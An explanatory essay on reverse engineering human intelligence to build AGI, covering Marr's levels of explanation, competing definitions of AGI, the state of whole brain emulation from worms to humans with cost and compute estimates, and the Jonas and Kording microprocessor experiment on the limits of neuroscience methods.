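# Reverse engineering human intelligence to build AGI, and how far an AGI could share the human picture of the world

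## What it means to reverse engineer human intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and perform roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the phrase to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who suggested it around 2001 as a title for a book Ben Goertzel was editing. Nobody has settled how best to build such a machine, but there is one working example of general intelligence to study, the human mind, which evolved.

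One route to AGI is to reverse engineer human intelligence. Reverse engineering a system means working out how it functions well enough to build another that works the same way. Engineers do this with a rival's engine, or with an old chip whose plans no longer exist. With a brain, the goal itself is unclear, because "works the same way" can mean several different things.

### Three levels of explanation

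The neuroscientist David Marr separated those meanings in his book *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as his example. The first question is what the register does and why. It adds prices, rather than multiplying them, because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition, so they explain why it is the right operation for the register. This is the computational level of explanation, which leaves out how the register represents numbers and how it is wired.

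The next level, representation and algorithm, describes how the register adds. It needs a way of representing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure for working on them, such as starting at the right and carrying. The last level is the hardware, which might be gears or transistors. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware.

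Marr thought that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, which matters for anyone who hopes to copy a brain. Knowing that a device adds does not reveal which of the many possible procedures it uses. A wiring diagram is hard to read without some idea of the problem the wiring solves, and Marr urged great caution in guessing the brain's algorithms from recordings of its cells. Behaviour helps somewhat, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under strain. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio abandoned their first algorithm for stereo vision (matching the images from the two eyes) as an account of the brain, mainly because of evidence from perception experiments, but they did not change their theory of what stereo vision has to compute.

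### From copying everything to copying nothing

We can order the ways of reverse engineering human intelligence by Marr's levels. The most thorough is to copy a whole brain, including its hardware, in enough detail to reproduce its algorithms, whether or not anybody understands them. Someone could copy a cash register wire by wire without knowing arithmetic. The obvious obstacle is the cost of scanning and running something as large as a human brain.

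A second option is to copy the brain's algorithms without reproducing its tissue. The goal is to find rules of learning, memory or inference that can run on other hardware. A machine built on these rules would be a brain-like AGI, though it would not resemble any particular person's brain. A designer could also copy only some of the algorithms. For example, the researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that supplies innate drives, and the first might be copied without the second.

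One could also copy only at the top level, taking human abilities or human goals as the specification and meeting it by any method that works. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind specify abilities by listing ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition. They propose to compare an AI system's scores with the distribution of scores that a broad sample of adults gets on the same tasks. Citing Marr, they look at what a system accomplishes and stay neutral on how. A machine might match people on all ten faculties and still have goals that no person would care about.

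The last option is to copy nothing from people, not even the choice of which problems to solve. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives one motive for this by claiming that human cognition "is not general in any meaningful way". If that is right, it is odd to include human abilities in the specification of a general machine. Real projects mix these options, and the systems that now lead the field are rather hard to classify.

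### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, using terms from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, even if its internal workings differ. An emulation reproduces those outputs through the same internal causal steps, at a stated level of detail.

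In one thought experiment, a language model is trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the diarist's phrasing and opinions and can write a convincing new entry. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the actual memory trace, or report that there was none. The reasoning is solid enough, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. Many different brain states could have produced the same pages, so the pages cannot determine which one did.

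An emulation is defined "at a stated level of detail", but nobody yet knows which details matter. Neurons and their connections might be enough, or a model might also need hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on a scale. Models at the lowest levels have invented connections, one type of neuron and no lasting change, while those at the highest have an accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which), diverse cell types, and connections that grow and die back. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. A model that qualifies as an emulation may still predict the original brain poorly, because predictive accuracy is measured separately.

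### How current models are made

Developers of today's frontier models (the most capable AI systems) begin with a generic artificial neural network, a very large collection of simple units joined by adjustable numerical weights. They train it to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text mostly written by people. After each prediction error, training adjusts the weights slightly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) attributes the breakthroughs of the past decade to making such networks and their training data bigger. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers or carries out tasks, some process scores the results, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The scores may come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would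 prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

None of this is reverse engineering, because developers do not take the network's algorithms from a brain. The networks do descend from a 1943 proposal by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to treat each nerve cell as an on-off logic device, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. But developers choose only the training objective, which belongs to Marr's top level, and the training process finds algorithms that they struggle to read. The results still depend on people, whose writing supplies most of the material and whose judgments shape many of the scores. Ku and colleagues report signs of both the difference from brains and the influence of people. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the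 time when it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. People don't miscount like that. But language models do share the well-known human failing of judging an argument valid more readily when its conclusion is believable.

### Process or performance

Whether a machine of this kind would be an AGI if it did everything people can do depends on the definition. Researchers disagree about whether AGI requires human-like processes or performance alone. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) survey the definitions in *Unsocial Intelligence* and find that this is one of the points on which the definitions differ. They class Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework as performance-based, and its developers prefer outcomes because outcomes are easier to measure. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by what it does, which is to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

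The boldest use of the performance standard so far is a 2026 essay in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argue that current language models already are AGI. According to Erika Johnson's article for the university's news site, they consider three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. They credit the models with the first two levels and note that hardly any human reaches the third. They also deny that intelligence must follow the human pattern. One of the four, Leon Bergen, says the models learned about the world through processes unlike human learning.

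Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, replied in the same journal that outputs cannot settle the matter. He argues that we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict tokens, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. No such rival explanation exists for humans. But token prediction describes only what the training rewarded, and Ku and colleagues call the algorithms that the network acquired opaque. Also, if neuroscience one day fully explained how brains produce behaviour, then by Vannacci's test people would seem not to be intelligent either.

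Other objections to performance as a standard for intelligence do not depend on any claim about mechanism. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the tasks themselves, which are usually chosen by the party claiming success. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), François Chollet objects that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general capacity to reason. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Joscha Bach raises a similar objection in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), saying that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that a list of achievements gives engineers no guidance about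 what to build.

A definition of AGI can set a standard for overall performance and still require particular human abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests separate human abilities, such as working memory and the storage of new long-term memories, because a system might pass broader tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. GPT-5, which has since been superseded, scored 57% overall in 2025 and 0% for long-term memory storage.

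The disagreement has practical effects. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, with the standard software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. So even a standard based on performance must specify which software counts as part of the system being tested.

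Whether a machine needs human-like processes to do what people do is an empirical question, so it should not be settled by definition. This is probably the best reason to keep such processes out of the definition, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention it in a footnote. A definition based on what a machine can learn and do leaves the question open.

### A picture of the world

Performance also doesn't settle how a system pictures the world. A mind's picture of the world is the set of concepts, causal beliefs, imagery and values it uses to represent how things are and could be. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues test common sense by asking what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Someone who answers that it breaks has a concept of glass and believes that brittle things break when they hit hard floors. She can probably also picture the shards, and she would want to keep a barefoot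 child away from them. A machine might give the same answer with some of this missing, or present in a form that no human has.

A representation is the internal state by which a brain or a model stands for a thing, a property or a situation. Marr observed that every representation makes some information explicit and leaves the rest in the background. For example, the number thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, and binary numerals make it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Roman numerals make multiplication hard, so the choice of representation also affects what is easy to do. Two minds could therefore hold all the same facts but find different things obvious. They could also have similar concepts but very different values, so two pictures of the world can be alike to different degrees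 in different respects.

### Three separate questions

People often treat three questions as one: whether human intelligence can be copied, whether it should be, and how closely the resulting AGI's picture of the world would match the human one. An answer to one does not settle the others.

A faithful emulation of a person would reproduce the person's fears and grudges along with their competence, and no finding in neuroscience can settle whether anyone ought to make one. Zanichelli and colleagues set the ethics aside, but they note that some people hope an AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. Even if nobody ever manages to copy a whole brain, developers would still have to decide whether to borrow some of its principles or its drives.

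Successfully copying the brain would not guarantee that an AGI shared the human picture of the world. A perfect copy of the brain's learning algorithms, trained only on radar echoes and share prices, would presumably form concepts that few people could follow. Conversely, a network whose design owes little to the brain can pick up human habits of judgment, along with facts, from training on human writing. A person who wants an AGI to see the world roughly as people do may also have good reasons not to want it built like a person. Shared concepts might make its plans easier to check, but human ambition would make them more worrying.

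## Scanning and simulating a whole human brain

Whole brain emulation, the most thorough way to copy human intelligence, was largely theoretical when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. Emulation requires recording a living brain's activity, mapping its wiring, fitting a computer model to the data, giving the model a body, and testing the result against the original. Zanichelli and colleagues report large advances at each step since 2008, nearly all in small animals. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

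Their survey covers four animals as well as humans. These are the most complete recordings and wiring maps it lists for each:

| Species | Neurons | Recording of activity | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half the neurons, 1.7 times a second | Whole nervous system, several individuals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Over 70,000 neurons, about once a second | Whole brain imaged, tracing still under correction |
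| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, 28 times a second, without resolving every neuron | Whole central nervous system (brain and nerve cord) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million neurons of the cortex | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny regions, in hospital patients | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, mostly uncorrected |

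### Recording a living brain

Most neurons communicate through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Recordings of spikes help modellers set the numbers in a model that a wiring map does not reveal, and later check the model's predictions. Electrodes time each spike accurately but record from a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging can record from far more. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they are active, and film the glow through a microscope. But the glow changes slowly, so separate spikes blur together.

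The larval zebrafish's brain is the easiest of these to film because it is transparent, but calcium imaging is roughly a hundred times too slow for its fastest neurons. Proteins that respond to voltage are faster. One team used them to record 25,000 to 33,000 neurons more than 200 times a second, though it has presented data from only one fish. Worms bend as they crawl, which makes it hard to keep track of which neuron is which. In flies, air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and scatter the light. Nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

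Whole-brain recording is much harder in mammals. A million neurons is only about 1% of a mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent whole-brain recording in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer what most of its neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably even for a worm.

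### Mapping the wiring

Wiring is easier to study than activity because it can be mapped in dead tissue, which does not move. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The first worm map, published in 1986, combined pieces of several worms and took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. For the adult fly, software did most of the tracing, but proofreading still took 33 person-years.

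The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for that first worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Some researchers hope to reach $1 per neuron, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

The $1 figure is based on plans to map the mouse brain. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes would take about five years and cost $200–300 million. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to twenty times its normal size, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out the connections. Protein labels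 give neurons distinct colours, and a Google tool called PATHFINDER does much of the proofreading.

Both mouse figures are projections. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at this resolution, and current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of it. A human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. If the Wellcome Trust's estimate is right, the same microscopes would need about 240,000 machine-years to scan one human brain. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) before compression. Each neuron may also cost more to map than in small brains, because mammalian neurons are large and branch in complicated ways, which makes errors slow to correct.

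Even a complete wiring map leaves out much of what a model needs. Electron microscopy shows where two neurons touch and how often, but very little about the receptors and other molecules that determine how strongly one affects the other. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues tested how much this matters in the worm. They activated neurons with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with.

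As many as 40–50% of the synaptic connections can vary between two worms of the same age and sex, so the wiring of one worm is only a rough guide to another's. Ideally, researchers would record the activity of an animal's brain and then map the wiring of that same brain, but they have rarely managed to do both. Researchers have recorded about two hours of activity from one zebrafish's brain, and a team is now reconstructing its wiring.

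### From a wiring map to a working model

The best-known model built on a complete map is the fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Each of its roughly 127,000 neurons follows the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Incoming signals raise the neuron's voltage, which leaks away over time. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. The strength of a connection is

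w = ± W × n

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons, and the sign depends on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits its targets. W is a single number for the whole brain. Shiu's team chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis (its feeding organ) fire at about 80% of its maximum.

*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that only the layout of the wiring and the synapse counts were measured. Software guessed from the microscope images whether each connection excites or inhibits. The simulated neurons all share one firing threshold and one set of time constants, because nobody can measure these for every cell.

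Despite all this, the model matched 91% of 164 experimental results, including tests in which researchers silenced or activated particular neurons in real flies. This is good evidence that wiring carries much of the information behind feeding and grooming. But both behaviors rely on fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a muscle, and the team had tuned W on one of them. The model's neurons also stay silent until stimulated, and the model leaves out hunger, which changes how a real fly reacts to sugar.

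The worm still hasn't been fully simulated, even though it has only 300 neurons and its wiring was mapped in 1986. Most of its neurons are thought to send graded signals rather than spikes, and the details of those signals depend on electrical properties that researchers have measured in only a few cells. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 neurons in fine detail inside a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. But many different settings often fit the same recordings, so a good match doesn't show that the synapses are right.

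Another approach is to predict neural activity from past activity without modeling the mechanism that produces it. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict about 20 steps, or about 15 seconds, ahead. If the error kept falling with more data as it did in their tests, predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation and not an emulation, because it would copy the worm's activity without its causes.

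A model of about 3,000 brainstem neurons in the fish, built from one animal's wiring, correctly predicted how groups of neurons in 20 other fish respond to eye position. Models of the mouse are bigger but are based on less complete data. In 2025, a team including Seattle's Allen Institute ran a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. No synapse-by-synapse map of that cortex exists, so the team built the model from databases of cell types and connections.

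The largest model of a human brain has the same weakness. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs (the chips that also run AI models). The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so it took about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain time. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons, let alone synapses. They also gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. Because nobody had measured the connections, the simulation could not have contained the scanned person's memories.

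University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a 2026 review that reaches a similar conclusion. The review's lead author, Ruohan Zhang, argues that the limit on fidelity is how much of a living brain researchers can measure over time, rather than how many neurons they can simulate. The review is about "digital twins", models of one person that take in new data as that person changes. Stanford University has since announced plans to build its own digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data to train it, and that its usefulness and feasibility remain in question.

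### A fly with a body

A brain without a body gets no sensory input and cannot act. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked through a sandpit, groomed itself and ate banana, beside an animation of its active brain. Eon presented it as the first complete fly brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

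Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team, which included Shiu, joined his brain model to an existing virtual body. When the body touches virtual sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One pair steers, another neuron sets forward speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

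The main objection is that the body's controllers produce most of the visible behavior. They had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only has to signal when to go and which way to turn. In a real fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon's model has none of them. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from the same month, suggests that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward.

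Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* gives good support to this objection. It describes another virtual fly, which walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. The network is not a model of a fly's brain, so realistic movement is poor evidence that a brain model works.

Eon concedes most of the technical points. It calls the visual activity in its model somewhat "decorative", because it barely affects what the fly does, and says the team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. It also says it has not proved that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. The dispute is mostly over the word "upload". Andregg says uploading comes in degrees, but the essay replies that by that standard Shiu's original model was already a partial upload. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and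 heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

None of this counts against the brain model itself, whose 164 comparisons with experiments came before the video. But the video cannot show whether the brain model matters to the behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a fair test would compare the model's internal activity with a real fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Another control would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the virtual fly can still perform the same behaviour. Lappalainen and colleagues ran similar tests on their model of the fly's visual system and found that its performance depended heavily on the correct wiring and signs.

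Such tests would be harder to arrange for a person. Mapping a brain at this resolution destroys it, so the emulation could be compared only with recordings, interviews and tests done beforehand. It might pass as the person in conversation and still have lost memories that nobody thought to ask about.

### Why a frozen brain cannot learn

In most of these models, synapse strengths never change. Such a model can react to input and hold information for a few seconds in activity that keeps circulating among its neurons. Once that activity dies down, no trace of the experience remains, and the model responds to the same input as it did before, however often it has received it. A real worm can learn to approach a smell it has encountered with food, because the experience leaves a lasting change in its nervous system. A human emulation with frozen synapses might recognise its family from old memories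 but be unable to form new ones.

An emulation therefore needs rules for how synapses change. A burst of spikes can weaken or strengthen a synapse for less than a second. Other changes build up over minutes or hours, and over days the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones. Experimenters have found, for example, that a synapse often strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. But they found such rules largely by stimulating cells in artificial patterns, and nobody knows how well the rules describe a brain during normal activity.

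Measuring the rule by which a synapse changes is difficult because it requires observing the same synapse before and after the change. The methods that show every synapse in detail only work on dead tissue, so each brain yields a single snapshot. Calcium imaging can follow a living brain over time, but it shows activity rather than the strength of each connection. Synaptic change also depends on chemistry that models mostly leave out. Sleep, stress, hormones and drugs all affect what people remember.

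One way round this is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each batch in a known way, preserve it at a chosen moment and measure its molecules. Every measurement uses up its sample, and the cells take one to three months to mature. A million measurements might cost about $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many would be needed to work out the rules. Detailed computer simulations of the molecules inside a synapse could replace some of the experiments, though they currently cost far more per measurement.

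Even small errors in the rules for learning may matter a lot because they accumulate, whereas errors in how a neuron fires might average out. An emulation could start as a good likeness of someone and, after a simulated month, have a different personality or no longer make sense.

### The computing power for one person

If a model updates each of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second, with about 8 arithmetic operations per update, emulating the brain would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Neurons account for only about 2% of that total. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second of the kind this task needs, so running one brain at normal speed would take about 200,000 chips.

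Most of those operations would be unnecessary. If a neuron fires about once a second, its synapses receive no spike in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps. A program can skip each synapse until a spike arrives and then calculate how the synapse has changed since the last one. This might cut the total computation by a factor of 10 to 50, even after allowing for the extra bookkeeping.

Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips must store the state of every synapse even when it is idle. Storing these states, along with the variables involved in learning, takes about 3.5 petabytes at reduced numerical precision. Each H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would require roughly 40,000 chips. If removing the weakest synapses could cut the total to one petabyte, about 10,000 chips might be enough. Nobody has tested whether a brain model would still work after that kind of pruning.

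A reasonable estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 chips, but it assumes software that nobody has run at this scale. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 GPUs and still ran 120 times slower than real time, with far fewer synapses than this estimate assumes. If speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, running it in real time would take about 1.7 million of them, though they were not H100s and the program was different. The synapse count is also uncertain. If Schons is right that neurons have 3,000 to 6,000 synapses each, the total is 1.5 to 3 times the 170 trillion used here, and the memory requirement grows in proportion.

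### When it might happen

Schons thinks that a human brain emulation is likely within the next few decades and that many of his readers will live to see one. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, one of whose researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, also put human emulation a few decades away. It cited estimates of three to eight years for complete emulations of the zebrafish and the fly. These forecasts depend heavily on funding. Schons says that scaling up to mice and humans would take an enormous investment.

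If AGI is built by other methods within 20 years, it will probably arrive before the first human emulation. Advanced AI could then speed up the tracing, the software and the design of experiments, but it could do little to shorten the weeks that tissue takes to prepare or the months that cultured neurons take to mature. A sensible team would also emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain. Even with AI's help, a human emulation would therefore take at least six months, and more likely over a year. Schons took up the subject because he hoped that emulation would make AI safer, but he is now less sure of that because AI is developing so fast.

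The two timelines are compatible, since "a few decades" describes progress at roughly today's pace. Both could be too optimistic if human neurons follow rules that can't be learned from small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, and then to apply those lessons to mammals whose activity nobody can fully record. If the lessons carry over, the remaining work is mostly scanning and computing, which money can buy. If they don't, it could be years before anyone can simulate a human brain, even with a perfect map of one.

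## Inferring the brain's computations from experiments

To build a brain-like AGI without copying anyone's brain, engineers would need to know the brain's algorithms. Microscopes don't show these directly, so neuroscientists have to infer them. They look at which abilities disappear when part of a brain is damaged, or record neurons and look for activity that tracks something in a task. Then they propose a model of the computation and check whether it reproduces the data. Any of these steps can go wrong, and mistakes are hard to notice because nobody knows the brain's actual algorithms to compare the results with.

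### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by applying the standard methods to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers fully understand. It was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had already mapped the connections among the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) from photographs of the silicon. Software based on that map can simulate every transistor accurately enough to run real games.

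Three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, stood in for an animal's behaviours. The chip started each game and ran it for ten seconds without a player, because the simulation was too slow and had no joystick. The aim was to test whether the methods would lead towards the account that computer engineering students learn. In that account, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out, for instance by adding two numbers. Adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

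The first analysis used the chip's wiring map. A program sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections, and several types matched real roles, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and nothing in the sorting indicated that the chip follows instructions.

If damage to a brain region abolishes an ability, neurologists infer that the region contributes to it. Jonas and Kording next tried the equivalent of such lesions, fixing each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

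| Effect of jamming one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each of the 186 does some small job, such as part of an addition, that one game happened to need while starting up, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors". A lesion can show that a part is necessary for a behaviour without showing what the part does. In a brain, a lesion can also fail to reveal a region's role, since other regions may take over its work.

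A tuning curve plots how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. Sharp tuning to a feature doesn't show that the neuron represents it. Jonas and Kording counted a transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown in the paper have no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

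Correlations between transistors were just as misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs switched almost independently, but the whole group was far more coordinated than it would have been if every transistor were independent. Real neurons show the same pattern, and researchers often hope it will reveal how neurons interact. Averaging activity over small areas of the chip produced rhythms much like brain waves, but the chip's rhythms were only by-products of its computation.

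The team also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of another's future. They correctly found that the registers (small stores of numbers) influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall they missed the influence in the other direction. The method measures prediction, and one region can help predict another without acting on it.

Dimensionality reduction summarises thousands of activity traces as mixtures of a few shared patterns. The version used here looks for two tables of non-negative numbers, W and H, such that

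X ≈ W × H

where X is the activity of every transistor over time, H holds the patterns, and W gives each transistor's share of each pattern. Jonas and Kording settled on six patterns by hand, because six gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Some patterns matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important. But someone who had discovered only these would still not know that the chip executes a program, and nobody has a list of 25 known signals for a brain.

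Jonas and Kording had complete data, so more data would not have helped. Their main difficulty was that starting a game uses many operations at once. If the chip had only been adding, the lesions might have revealed the adder. A theory would also have helped, because someone who suspects that a chip contains adders can search for them. They used textbook methods without the long cycle of guessing and testing that scientists usually go through. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against expecting large datasets to reveal algorithms on their own, but weak evidence that a determined investigator would fail to find them.

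### Is a chip enough like a brain?

In Communications of the ACM, Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, objected that brains and processors are "not really comparable" and that one group's failure with a chip does not mean a whole field will fail with brains. He agreed that data without theory is not enough, pointing out that astronomers had catalogued the planets' motions long before Newton explained them.

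Jonas and Kording concede that the chip differs from the brain in many ways, but argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It behaves the same way every time, and the experimenters had access to every part of it.

Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, and Donkey Kong was stored outside the chip, so no transistor was dedicated to the game. The essay *Is the mind a program?* argues that brains, by contrast, have no such separation between software and hardware. Engineers wanted the separation so that one program could run on many machines, and it is unclear what evolution would have gained from it. If the essay is right, a brain's abilities depend on its own wiring, and damage to that wiring should be more informative than damage to a general-purpose chip. This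 weakens the lesion result as a warning about brain research, but it does little to make tuning curves or rhythms more reliable, because those can mislead in any system where activity in one part depends on activity elsewhere.

### Copying the parts without understanding the whole

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded Carboncopies, had used a similar comparison to reach a more hopeful conclusion. In the interview *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he proposes drawing a box around a small piece of brain, choosing the signals that matter, and working out how the piece turns inputs into outputs. For an unknown chip component, the relevant signals would be voltages above or below a threshold, and its heat could be ignored. As a proof of principle, he cites Ted Berger's work on a prosthetic hippocampus (a brain structure essential for memory), which models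 the timing and patterns of spikes. Koene also accepts the 2008 emulation roadmap's assumption that emulating a brain requires understanding its parts and their interactions, but not the whole. He adds that requiring an atomically precise duplicate would also rule out emulating a Mac on a PC.

The chip experiment partly supports him. Its simulator ran Donkey Kong because a team had copied the wiring, even though the later analysis could not explain how the chip worked. But the team knew exactly what a transistor does, and nobody knows neurons that well. The team also failed to photograph the layer containing another 1,018 transistors and had to infer them from the layout of the circuit, which required some knowledge of how such chips work. Koene himself criticises the roadmap for concentrating on structure and neglecting how to identify what each part does, and he wants extensive recordings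 of activity alongside the wiring map.

Copying the brain's low-level structure would produce an emulation, which might be all that someone like Koene wants, but most of the work of building a brain-like AGI would remain. An essay in The New Atlantis points out that a low-level simulation of a complex system is as hard to understand as the system itself. An engineer who wanted to keep the brain's way of learning but leave out its desire for status would have to know which parts produce each. A running emulation would be excellent for experiments, since researchers could silence any neuron, rewind and try again. But Jonas and Kording could do the same with the chip, and they still needed better questions to ask about it.

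### Turing's small program

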